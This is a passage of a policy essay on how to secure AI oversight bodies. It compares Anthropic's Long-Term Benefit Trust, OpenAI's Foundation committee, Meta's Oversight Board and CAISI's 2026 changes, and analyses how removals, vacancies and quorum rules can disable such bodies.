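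Staying out of a developer's cases is not enough for a member who owns its shares, because that member can also profit when the body blocks a rival's model. With about five developers in the market, the member would have a financial interest in nearly every decision. New members should sell all shares in developers before they take office, and anyone who cannot yet sell should wait to join.

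## Securing an oversight body that an AI company creates

*Trump v. Slaughter* applies only to federal officers, so a company can still protect the members of an oversight body it creates. It can promise them fixed terms, removal only for stated faults, funding it cannot take back and the right to stop a release. But the company writes these rules, and it may be able to rewrite them when following them would cost it money.

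### How a company can bind itself

Of the ways to secure an oversight body, a published policy binds the company least. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* criticises Anthropic for removing, on 25 February 2026, most of a pledge not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. Because the pledge was only in a safety policy, Anthropic needed neither a stockholder vote nor a court's approval to make the change.

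A company's charter is harder to change. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. The charter can require a larger majority, though founders with enough votes can meet it.

A special class of shares gives more protection. The charter can let the holder of the shares elect certain directors, and Delaware law generally gives the holder a separate vote on any charter amendment that would remove this right. A trust can hold the shares, and the trustees must then use them for the purpose set out in the trust agreement. That agreement may have its own clause on who can amend it, so anyone judging the arrangement has to read both documents.

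The oversight body's funding needs separate protection. A company can pay an irrevocable endowment into a trust, which protects the money already paid but not future contributions. If the controlling body is a charity, the state attorney general can sue directors who neglect its purpose, an outside check that an ordinary company doesn't have.

To judge any of these arrangements, a reader needs to know who picks the members' successors, who funds the body, who can amend its rules, and who can sue when somebody breaks them. An endowment, for example, is of little use if the company can choose friendly members to spend it.

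### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees and directors

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its board. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

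The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. Its holder can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of the company's planned stock-market listing. The share has no vote on general stockholder business and no claim on profits.

The five trustees serve one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic said when it announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The company apparently cannot veto their choice, and no government, court or outside group takes part. Because terms are short, a trustee who falls out with the others could lose the seat within a year.

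The membership has changed quickly. When former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined this summer, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed Cuéllar among the other trustees. The October list in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) omits Cuéllar. It names Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The fifth seat was empty.

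Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of these four became known for work on it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees could hire technical advisers, but the Class T share brings in no income, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, presumably Anthropic.

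A vacancy has also weakened the trust's control of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), described the seven board seats as they stood on 7 October. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held two, and investors with preferred stock had elected a third director. The other four seats belonged to the trust, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. With three directors on each side, the chief executive could break a tie, so for about five months the trust had a majority of the seats but not of the votes. The trustees could have filled the empty seat at any time.

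Even with all its directors in place, the trust has to work through them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. To stop the release of a model, the trustees would have to learn of it in time, persuade their directors to vote against it and replace any who refused. The new majority could then order the chief executive to halt the release, or dismiss him.

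Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which republished a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. The trust can do so through its power to dismiss directors, but only if the trustees act early enough. The charter helps by requiring Anthropic to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. However, directors owe their duties to the company, not the trustees, so they may refuse a request and accept dismissal.

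### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Just before the share sale, Anthropic will issue one Class F share to a holding company owned by its seven co-founders. This share will carry 50.1 per cent of the vote on general stockholder business, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors will hold the other 49.9 per cent. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the company added the founders' share after the first draft of the filing.

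The founders own about a tenth of Anthropic between them, counting some stock options, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock. They can do so without losing the vote, because each continuing founder has one vote inside the holding company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the holding company's whole 50.1 per cent share of the vote. If no majority agrees, that share is divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. If only three founders were left, two could control the share, which lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

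The Class F share does not let the founders elect or remove the trust's directors. The founders could still get around the trust if they could change its powers, and the rules on that have shifted since 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the original terms, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. In October, loops examined the charter and found no such override. To convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, the other stockholders needed the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

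On thezvi's reading, the October filing lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The filing creates a Class E share for employees other than the founders, which carries no claim on profits but gives them votes on a few matters, probably including changes to the trust.

If so, insiders now hold a power that used to belong to investors. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported on a paper in which Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust if it went too far. Under the new structure, public investors could not do this against the founders' wishes. But the trust most needs to be able to restrain the founders, two of whom run the company.

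The need for employees' votes is a real obstacle, since many joined Anthropic for its stated mission. But they also own stock and depend on the founders for their jobs, so it would be unwise to count on them in a dispute over a profitable model.

Outsiders can do little to enforce the arrangement. The 2023 terms let the company, and stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust. Stockholders can also sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose if they own 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2 per cent would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold that comes with listing will let far more people sue. They would rarely win, because Delaware courts accept a balance chosen by informed directors with no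 personal interest, unless no sensible person would approve it. Someone harmed by a model who owned no shares could not bring this kind of case.

### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

OpenAI's first board had more legal power than Anthropic's trust has now. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its directors kept control when it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. They chose their own successors, and no investor could remove them.

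On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, which would have left the directors in control of a company with almost no staff. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that many of these employees owned equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. The dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value.

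Altman returned after five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after a law firm hired by the new directors reviewed the events surrounding his removal. The firm found that the old board had acted within its legal discretion but in haste, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

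The directors lost because the staff could leave together, not because a court overturned the dismissal or anyone amended the charter. No rule about appointments or removal could have stopped the staff from leaving. The board might have done better with more preparation, since it gave employees almost no evidence for its decision and had not secured Microsoft's support in advance. But it is hard to see what evidence would have persuaded most employees to give up so much money.

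Fried concludes, more harshly, that the directors defeated their own purpose. The chief executive they distrusted is still in charge, and many leading safety researchers and the directors most concerned with safety have left.

### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI later wanted to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because the parent was a Delaware charity with its assets in California. Both negotiated conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead in October 2025.

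Under these conditions the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns. The company must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

The conditions also strengthened OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI reorganised it as an independent committee in September 2024, the committee could delay a release only "along with the full board". The committee now belongs to the Foundation and can order a halt even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is the closest to a veto over releases at any of the companies discussed here.

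The people who would have to enforce this arrangement are also the people it restrains, which weakens it. In June 2026 nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board. If that board ignored an order from the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's directors would be voting to dismiss themselves. The Foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, so a long delay could cost it billions of dollars. Anthropic's trust does not have this financial conflict because its share has no economic rights.

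The attorneys general anticipated part of the problem. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he is allowed to attend the company's board meetings. The Foundation also had a year, until late October 2026, to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. Two directors can object to a decision and ask for documents, but they cannot outvote the rest. Overlap can also be useful, because a committee whose members all sat outside the company could miss what its managers were planning.

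Just Security notes that the committee does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June followed a government request. The public does not know whether the committee has ever held back a model on its own.

The two attorneys general hold most of the power to sue. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and donor, sued over its change of direction, but a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The attorneys general had most influence before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed their agreement. To enforce the conditions now, they would have to prove a breach and spend public money against a very rich opponent. They can also relax the conditions. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to, should its structure get in the way of a share sale.

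### What Meta gave up to its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether Facebook, Instagram and Threads should carry particular posts. It doesn't deal with AI models. Meta must follow the board's rulings. In a recent case, Meta had removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, and it reversed that decision after the board overruled it.

Meta's Oversight Board has many of the protections that members of an independent agency would ask for. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Its trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member voted. An irrevocable trust funds the board, and Meta pledged $130 million to it in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can amend the board's charter only if both the trustees and the board agree.

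*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations at least in part. That figure may overstate the board's influence, because it includes partial adoption and a company will more readily accept advice that is easy to follow.

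The board's independence comes with a narrow remit. A ruling on one post has almost no effect on Meta, which still sets the policies that affect billions of posts. Meta did not need the board's permission to end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. A similar body at an AI company might have a binding say over individual chatbot answers but none over whether to release the next model.

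Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Oversight Board. It cannot take back what it has paid, but it can decline to pay more when the money runs out. Members who want the board to continue have a reason to avoid a complete break with Meta, even if nobody threatens them.

### Why Google's council lasted nine days

Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. The dispute was mainly about the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Her defenders replied that a council on technology that affects everybody should include conservatives. Critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company, and the privacy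 researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat.

Google had picked all eight members and announced them together. Outsiders could not nominate candidates or object to them beforehand, so opponents of James's appointment had to campaign publicly after it was made. Google had not said on what grounds it could remove a member. If it had dismissed James, other members would have learned that a petition could get them removed. Keeping her would have prolonged the staff revolt. Dissolving the council was the easiest option, and it broke no enforceable promise.

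An objection period before the appointments took effect would have let Google argue about one candidate without putting the other seven seats at risk, though it would not have settled the political disagreement.

| Body | Who picks successors | Who can amend or end it | Who pays | Who can enforce the rules in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading of the filing | Presumably Anthropic | The company and some long-standing stockholders, under the 2023 terms |
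| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors | OpenAI, within conditions that the attorneys general can relax | OpenAI and its Foundation | Mainly the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board | Meta, the trustees and the board must agree on charter changes | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Users have no clear right to sue |
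| Google's 2019 council | Google | Google | Google | Nobody |

### Can a company copy an independent agency?

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, the legal researcher Caputo (2024) argued that an AI company can secure an oversight body it creates. He wanted companies to keep a strong board or trust at the top and add protected safety teams below it. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the internal safety group that decided which risks to report to the board. A board with a veto would have had trouble using it if that group did not report a danger. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to the group, that its members be protected from removal, and that a separate fund pay for their work whether or not the company grew. He accepted that this would slow the company down.

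Congress can no longer give most agency heads the protection he wanted to copy, but a company can still write it into an employment contract that a court will enforce. A court would usually award money rather than reinstate the person, so the contract should promise several years' pay. That would at least make it expensive to dismiss someone for an unwelcome report.

A company can undo an oversight body it creates, which is the usual objection to such bodies. Congress can likewise abolish any agency it has created, but only by passing a law through both houses in public and getting the president's signature or overriding a veto. Google ended its council with a short statement. A body is more secure when more people with different interests must agree before the company can change the rules, and when they must do so openly. By that standard, Meta's board is fairly secure. Anthropic's trust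 is harder to judge while the trust agreement remains unpublished.

A company can also bypass an oversight body without changing the rules that protect it. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever agreed to keep them when it bought the company in 2000. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings. Unilever left the directors in their seats but responded to the pressure by giving the Israeli firm permanent rights to the brand there, the result the directors had most wanted to avoid. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.

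Fried and Reiter conclude from this case that investors need a way to remove such guardians. They are right that someone should be able to remove people who can do great damage. But investors in an AI company gain from releases, so they would be most likely to use this power when the guardians blocked a valuable model. It would be safer to let a court or an attorney general remove guardians, and only after finding misconduct.

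A company that wanted its promise to last could therefore give some control to someone it does not employ. It could agree with a state attorney general that changes to the body's powers take effect only with the state's consent, or only a year after they are published. The year's delay would prevent the company from changing the rules during a dispute over one model. Members could choose their own successors from public nominations, and a named outside organisation could have the right to sue.

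Funding is the easiest part of an oversight body to secure. thezvi puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, so a $1 billion endowment would take less than 1 per cent of them. At a 4 per cent return, it would yield $40 million a year, enough for a serious technical staff if the company also had to provide computing power for tests. The endowment should not hold the company's own shares, because members would then lose money whenever they delayed a release.

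None of this would stop a repeat of November 2023, when OpenAI's staff were ready to move to Microsoft. A rule that binds one company's models does not restrict what its researchers build for another employer, so an oversight body created by a company is weakest when most of the company's staff want the release that the body is trying to stop.

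## Recognising a takeover through removals, vacancies or budgets

A government can take control of a public oversight body without repealing any of its rules, just as a company can bypass a body it created. Dismissing members is the most direct way. The methods below usually leave a public trace, but most of these traces can also have an innocent cause, such as a tight budget or a director leaving for a better job.

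| Method | Visible sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing members | Dismissal letters, which the members often make public | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, January 2025 |
| Leaving seats empty | No nominee months after a vacancy | Federal Trade Commission since March 2025 |
| Naming acting heads | "Acting" still in the title after the promised date for a successor | CAISI since July 2026 |
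| Adding seats | A law that enlarges the body, then quick appointments | Hungary's constitutional court, from 11 judges to 15 in 2011 |
| Shortening terms | A reorganisation that ends current terms early | Hungary's data protection commissioner, 2011 |
| Rerouting reporting lines | Staff report to officials outside their own department | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
| Cutting the budget | Lower funding, lost posts, cancelled tests | The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, 2025 |
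| Moving powers to a new office | An order or bill that gives the same work to somebody else | CAISI, June and July 2026 |
| Stopping publication | Overdue reports, deleted web pages | CAISI, May and June 2026 |

Vacancies attract less attention than dismissals because nothing happens on any particular day. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats and left their seats empty. Only Republicans remain, yet the commission still complies with its limit on members from any one party.

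Budget cuts to an oversight body do more damage when its public reports stop too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed cutting $300 million from the Pentagon office that checks whether new weapons work. In June, the Government Accountability Office warned that the Pentagon would field new weapons faster than the office could catch their faults, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Now that the public reports have been scrapped, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that is happening.

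Outsiders can notice a missing report or nominee only if they know what to expect. It therefore helps if the law creating a body sets dates for its reports, and if someone outside the body keeps a record of who holds each seat, what its budget is and who sees its findings first.

### CAISI from April to November 2026

CAISI has no voting members and no veto. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and developers voluntarily let it test their models. No statute defines its duties or protects its director, so the current administration probably needed nobody's permission for the changes it made. Even so, CAISI's history this year is the best available guide to what could happen to a stronger regulator in the same department.

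In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director of CAISI. He lasted four days, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The department's milder account, reported in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), is that it decided on Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still being onboarded. On either account, the administration reversed its choice within days and did not have to publish a reason.

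The reporting line began to shift at about the same time, though the public did not learn of it until October. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that, around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

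In May the department deleted the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Trump's executive order of 2 June then gave the central task, testing models' hacking abilities, to the Treasury and two security agencies. The order requires them to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but does not mention CAISI. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

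On 9 June the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share its results within the government. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's models off the market. CAISI seems to have tested the model just beforehand, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision.

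Both Republicans and Democrats objected to the pause. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help private researchers and companies.

CAISI still published some of its work. It completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July, and the key findings are on a page that names CAISI (2026) as the tester. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

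These releases describe hacking ability in some detail, which makes it harder to explain the pause by security alone. An official could answer that details about the strongest American models would help attackers more. But Khanna complained that CAISI had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and withholding those does little to stop hackers. Under Trump's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study this subject and, where appropriate, publish what it found.

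Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than three weeks, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. More than three months later it had not named one. Federal law limits how long most Senate-confirmed posts can have an acting head, but the Senate does not confirm CAISI's director, so that limit does not apply.

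The July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced three days after Fall's resignation, does not mention CAISI. The sponsors' earlier draft would have kept the work at CAISI and authorised $100 million for it. The July bill authorises no money for the new under secretary's office. The change does not necessarily mean the sponsors were hostile to CAISI, since one of them, Representative Jay Obernolte, has called for a law to make it permanent. A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do so with $20 million. But if Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, the new office would have legal powers and CAISI would have none.

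CAISI's budget is small, but nobody appears to have cut it this year. Congress gives it $10 million, and Transformer puts its 2026 total at about $15 million by including a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares the $10 million with a British budget about eight times as large, while Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's total. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. With so little money, CAISI depends on temporary loans and other departments' goodwill, which gives those departments influence over it.

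By October the centre had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump had also created a White House group to coordinate AI policy. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. By that account, the centre had also stopped publishing its research.

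Later that month the White House replaced Cairncross. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His intended successor, Kirsten Davies, could not serve until the Senate confirmed her. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton therefore took the post temporarily, while remaining director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force. If the October plan went ahead, some of the government's model testers now answer partly to the director of national intelligence.

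The evidence for these changes is uneven. The Commerce Department has confirmed the change of directors, and the June order and the July bill are public. Reports of the informal reporting line rely on unnamed officials, although two news organisations found it separately. Critics fear the White House altering CAISSI's findings, but no leaked test result shows that it has done so.

### Whether working closer to the president could help

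ABC News reports that some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because bringing the centre's officials closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. June's events give this view some support, since test results have little value if nobody with power reads them. CAISI tested Anthropic's model from inside NIST, while officials and business leaders the president listened to decided what to do about it.

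Britain offers some encouragement too. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and no regulatory powers, yet Transformer considers it more influential across government. In the safety documents they published for their summer models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The institute has had an interim director since September 2025, so a temporary head does not necessarily mean that a body has lost its independence.

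Unlike CAISSI, the British institute kept its name on published findings. A body that only advises can influence a decision by persuading officials privately or by telling the public what it found. CAISSI has given up much of its ability to speak publicly in exchange for better access to officials, and by November there was no sign that it had also received more money. The same exchange would be worse for a body with a veto. Such a body could stop a model without the president's attention, so moving closer to the White House would mainly make it easier for the president to influence its votes.

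### Other American bodies that lost members

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board brought together officials and private security experts to investigate major hacks. In 2024 it had blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to American officials' email. The dismissals halted its work while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the whole board of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reports that this left the agency with no board, director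 or deputy director, and that the White House gave its reason three days later.

On 27 January 2025, Trump dismissed only the Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes. The board has five seats and a quorum of three. One seat was already vacant, so removing the three Democrats left a single Republican, and the board could no longer open new investigations or issue formal reports of its own. The dismissals also affected Europe, because the European Commission had cited the board's oversight when it decided in 2023 that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States.

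On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whom he had first nominated in 2020 and whose term ran until 2029. The dismissal turned a three-to-two Democratic majority into a tie. One Republican's term then ended, and he had to leave until the Senate reconfirmed him in late July. Another Republican resigned soon afterwards. For several months the commission had just the three members it needed for a quorum, so one more departure would have stopped it from voting.

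The SEC has repeatedly replaced members of the PCAOB, the board that inspects auditors. Members have staggered five-year terms, but the SEC can dismiss them at will. It replaced the entire board in December 2017 under Jay Clayton, who now chairs the Super Intelligence Force. In June 2021, under a Democratic chair, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair and invited applications for all five seats. In July 2025, again under a Republican chair, it asked the PCAOB's next chair to leave, and in January 2026 it named a successor and three other new members.

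The 2017 change followed the leak of inspection plans to KPMG, which was a reason to want new leadership. But replacing most of the board after each change of party defeats the purpose of staggered terms. It also affects the board's rules. In August 2025, a month after the chair left, the board postponed for a year a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. Audit firms had asked for more time, so the delay might have happened anyway. Still, a firm that expects a new board every four years has good reason to delay spending on a rule the next board may drop.

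### What happens when a board loses its quorum

Suppose a five-seat body that oversees frontier models has a quorum of three, and the president dismisses three members. The two who remain cannot take a valid vote. If developers need the body's approval before release, they cannot release any new models. But if they may release a model after 30 days unless the body objects, they can release every new model once that period ends, including any that the two remaining members believe to be dangerous.

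Suppose developers submit two models a month, two are waiting when the members are dismissed, and their replacements take six months to arrive. Under the approval rule, 14 models are waiting when the body can vote again. Under the 30-day rule, 12 of the 14 have already passed, and the new members can review only the two submitted in the last month. If a developer has published the weights of any of those 12, nobody can recall the copies.

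For a body with *n* seats, *v* of them vacant, and a quorum of *q*, it takes

*n* − *v* − *q* + 1

removals to stop it from voting. That is three for the full body in the example but only two if one seat is already empty. A president can therefore begin by simply not filling a vacancy, and dismiss fewer people later.

| Default rule | Effect of losing the quorum | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Release needs approval | No new model comes out | People who want a halt; developers whose models are already on sale |
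| Release after 30 days without objection | Every new model comes out | Developers with a model ready; officials who want it released |
| Release is free, but the body can order a stop at any time | No model can be stopped, including those already on sale | All developers, including the most careless |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees American pipelines and electricity markets, had the first two kinds of rule at the same time. It has five seats and a quorum of three. In February 2017 one of its three remaining members resigned, a week after Trump had replaced him as chair, and the commission could not vote again until August. Large gas pipelines need its approval, so several projects worth billions of dollars had to wait. But new electricity rates normally take effect after 60 days unless the commission intervenes, so the vacancy could have helped utilities that wanted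 to charge more.

The WTO's Appellate Body is an even clearer case. It needs three judges to hear an appeal, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States has blocked all appointments. A ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses a case can appeal to a body that cannot hear it and keep the disputed policy. The vacancies therefore help any government that loses a case, not only the United States.

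Under an approval rule, a body with no members can't approve any models, which keeps dangerous ones from being released. But a long halt would also create strong pressure to get rid of the body. Developers with finished models would lose money every day, and some of those models could help hospitals or defend networks. Congress or the courts might then remove the approval requirement altogether. The voluntary scheme in the June order avoids this problem by leaving release to the developer.

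### Keeping a body able to vote

Holdover clauses, which let members stay after their terms end until a successor arrives, protect against vacancies that build up slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lacks one, so it lost a member in the summer of 2025 while he waited for Senate confirmation. But these clauses don't protect members whom the president dismisses, and *Slaughter* has made most dismissals at federal commissions lawful.

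Deputies who take over automatically offer more protection, since they can start the same day. The federal law on vacancies often lets the deputy of a Senate-confirmed official step in, but it excludes members of most independent commissions, so an AI statute would need its own clause. The Senate could confirm a deputy along with each member. A president could dismiss the deputies too, but that would take more dismissals and be more conspicuous.

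A board can also prepare by delegating some decisions to its staff before it loses its quorum. The energy commission did this in 2017, so its staff could still suspend new rates and make them subject to refund. The delegation needs a clear basis in statute. The National Labor Relations Board decided almost 600 cases with only two of its five members from 2008 to 2010, but the Supreme Court held in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that the two had no authority to decide them. An AI statute could let a senior career scientist extend a hold on a model until the quorum returns, without letting that person approve or ban anything permanently. Developers might argue in court that such an official needs a superior who can review each extension.

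Deadlines for appointments are weak on their own, because a court is unlikely to order a president to nominate somebody and cannot make senators vote yes. Missing a deadline needs to have a consequence for whoever gains from the vacancy. The statute could stop the clock on the 30-day rule whenever the body lacks a quorum, so that a president who wanted models released would have to fill the seats. But a president who wanted a halt could then get one by emptying the seats, so the clock should probably restart after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. After that, the career scientist could keep holding only the models that failed a specified test. A state has a simpler option, because its law can let legislative leaders fill any seat that the governor leaves empty for 90 days.

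Lowering the quorum would keep the body working but make a takeover easier. The FTC counts its quorum as a majority of the commissioners in office, not of all five seats, so it could keep deciding cases after Trump dismissed the two Democrats. If the five-seat AI body used that rule, the two members left after three dismissals could approve or block any model. With a fixed quorum of three, the president would first have to get at least one new member confirmed by the Senate.

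## Judging whether a change of membership is legitimate

*Slaughter* made most dismissals at federal commissions lawful, so people judging a dismissal can no longer learn much from whether the president followed the law. They also need to ask whether it was legitimate. A change of membership is legitimate if people who dislike the result still have good reason to accept it, which is a different test from legality, where the change only has to follow the rules in force.

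A change can meet one standard and fail the other. A legislature may lawfully add seats to a commission in the week before the commission votes on a model, and critics could still fairly call that rigging the vote. The National Labor Relations Board acted unlawfully when it issued decisions with only two members, but this was a fair way to keep working because the members came from different parties and issued decisions only when they agreed.

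Legitimacy also has practical effects. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf links it to whether people comply with decisions or turn to disobedience and protest. An AI commission needs acceptance from developers, which could lobby Congress to abolish it, and from voters, whose support would help it survive the lobbying.

### Three sources of legitimacy

Scharpf distinguishes "input" legitimacy, which comes from giving the people affected a say, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. It comes from the quality of the process between input and output, which covers how well the process works, how open it is, whom it includes and whether officials answer for it.

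An American AI commission would get most of its input legitimacy from the elected president and senators who choose its members. That leaves out people in other countries, who are also affected by the models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on an industry-funded AI watchdog, allied governments would probably be reluctant to accept the watchdog's standards. The American public would probably not trust it either if it tested only for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

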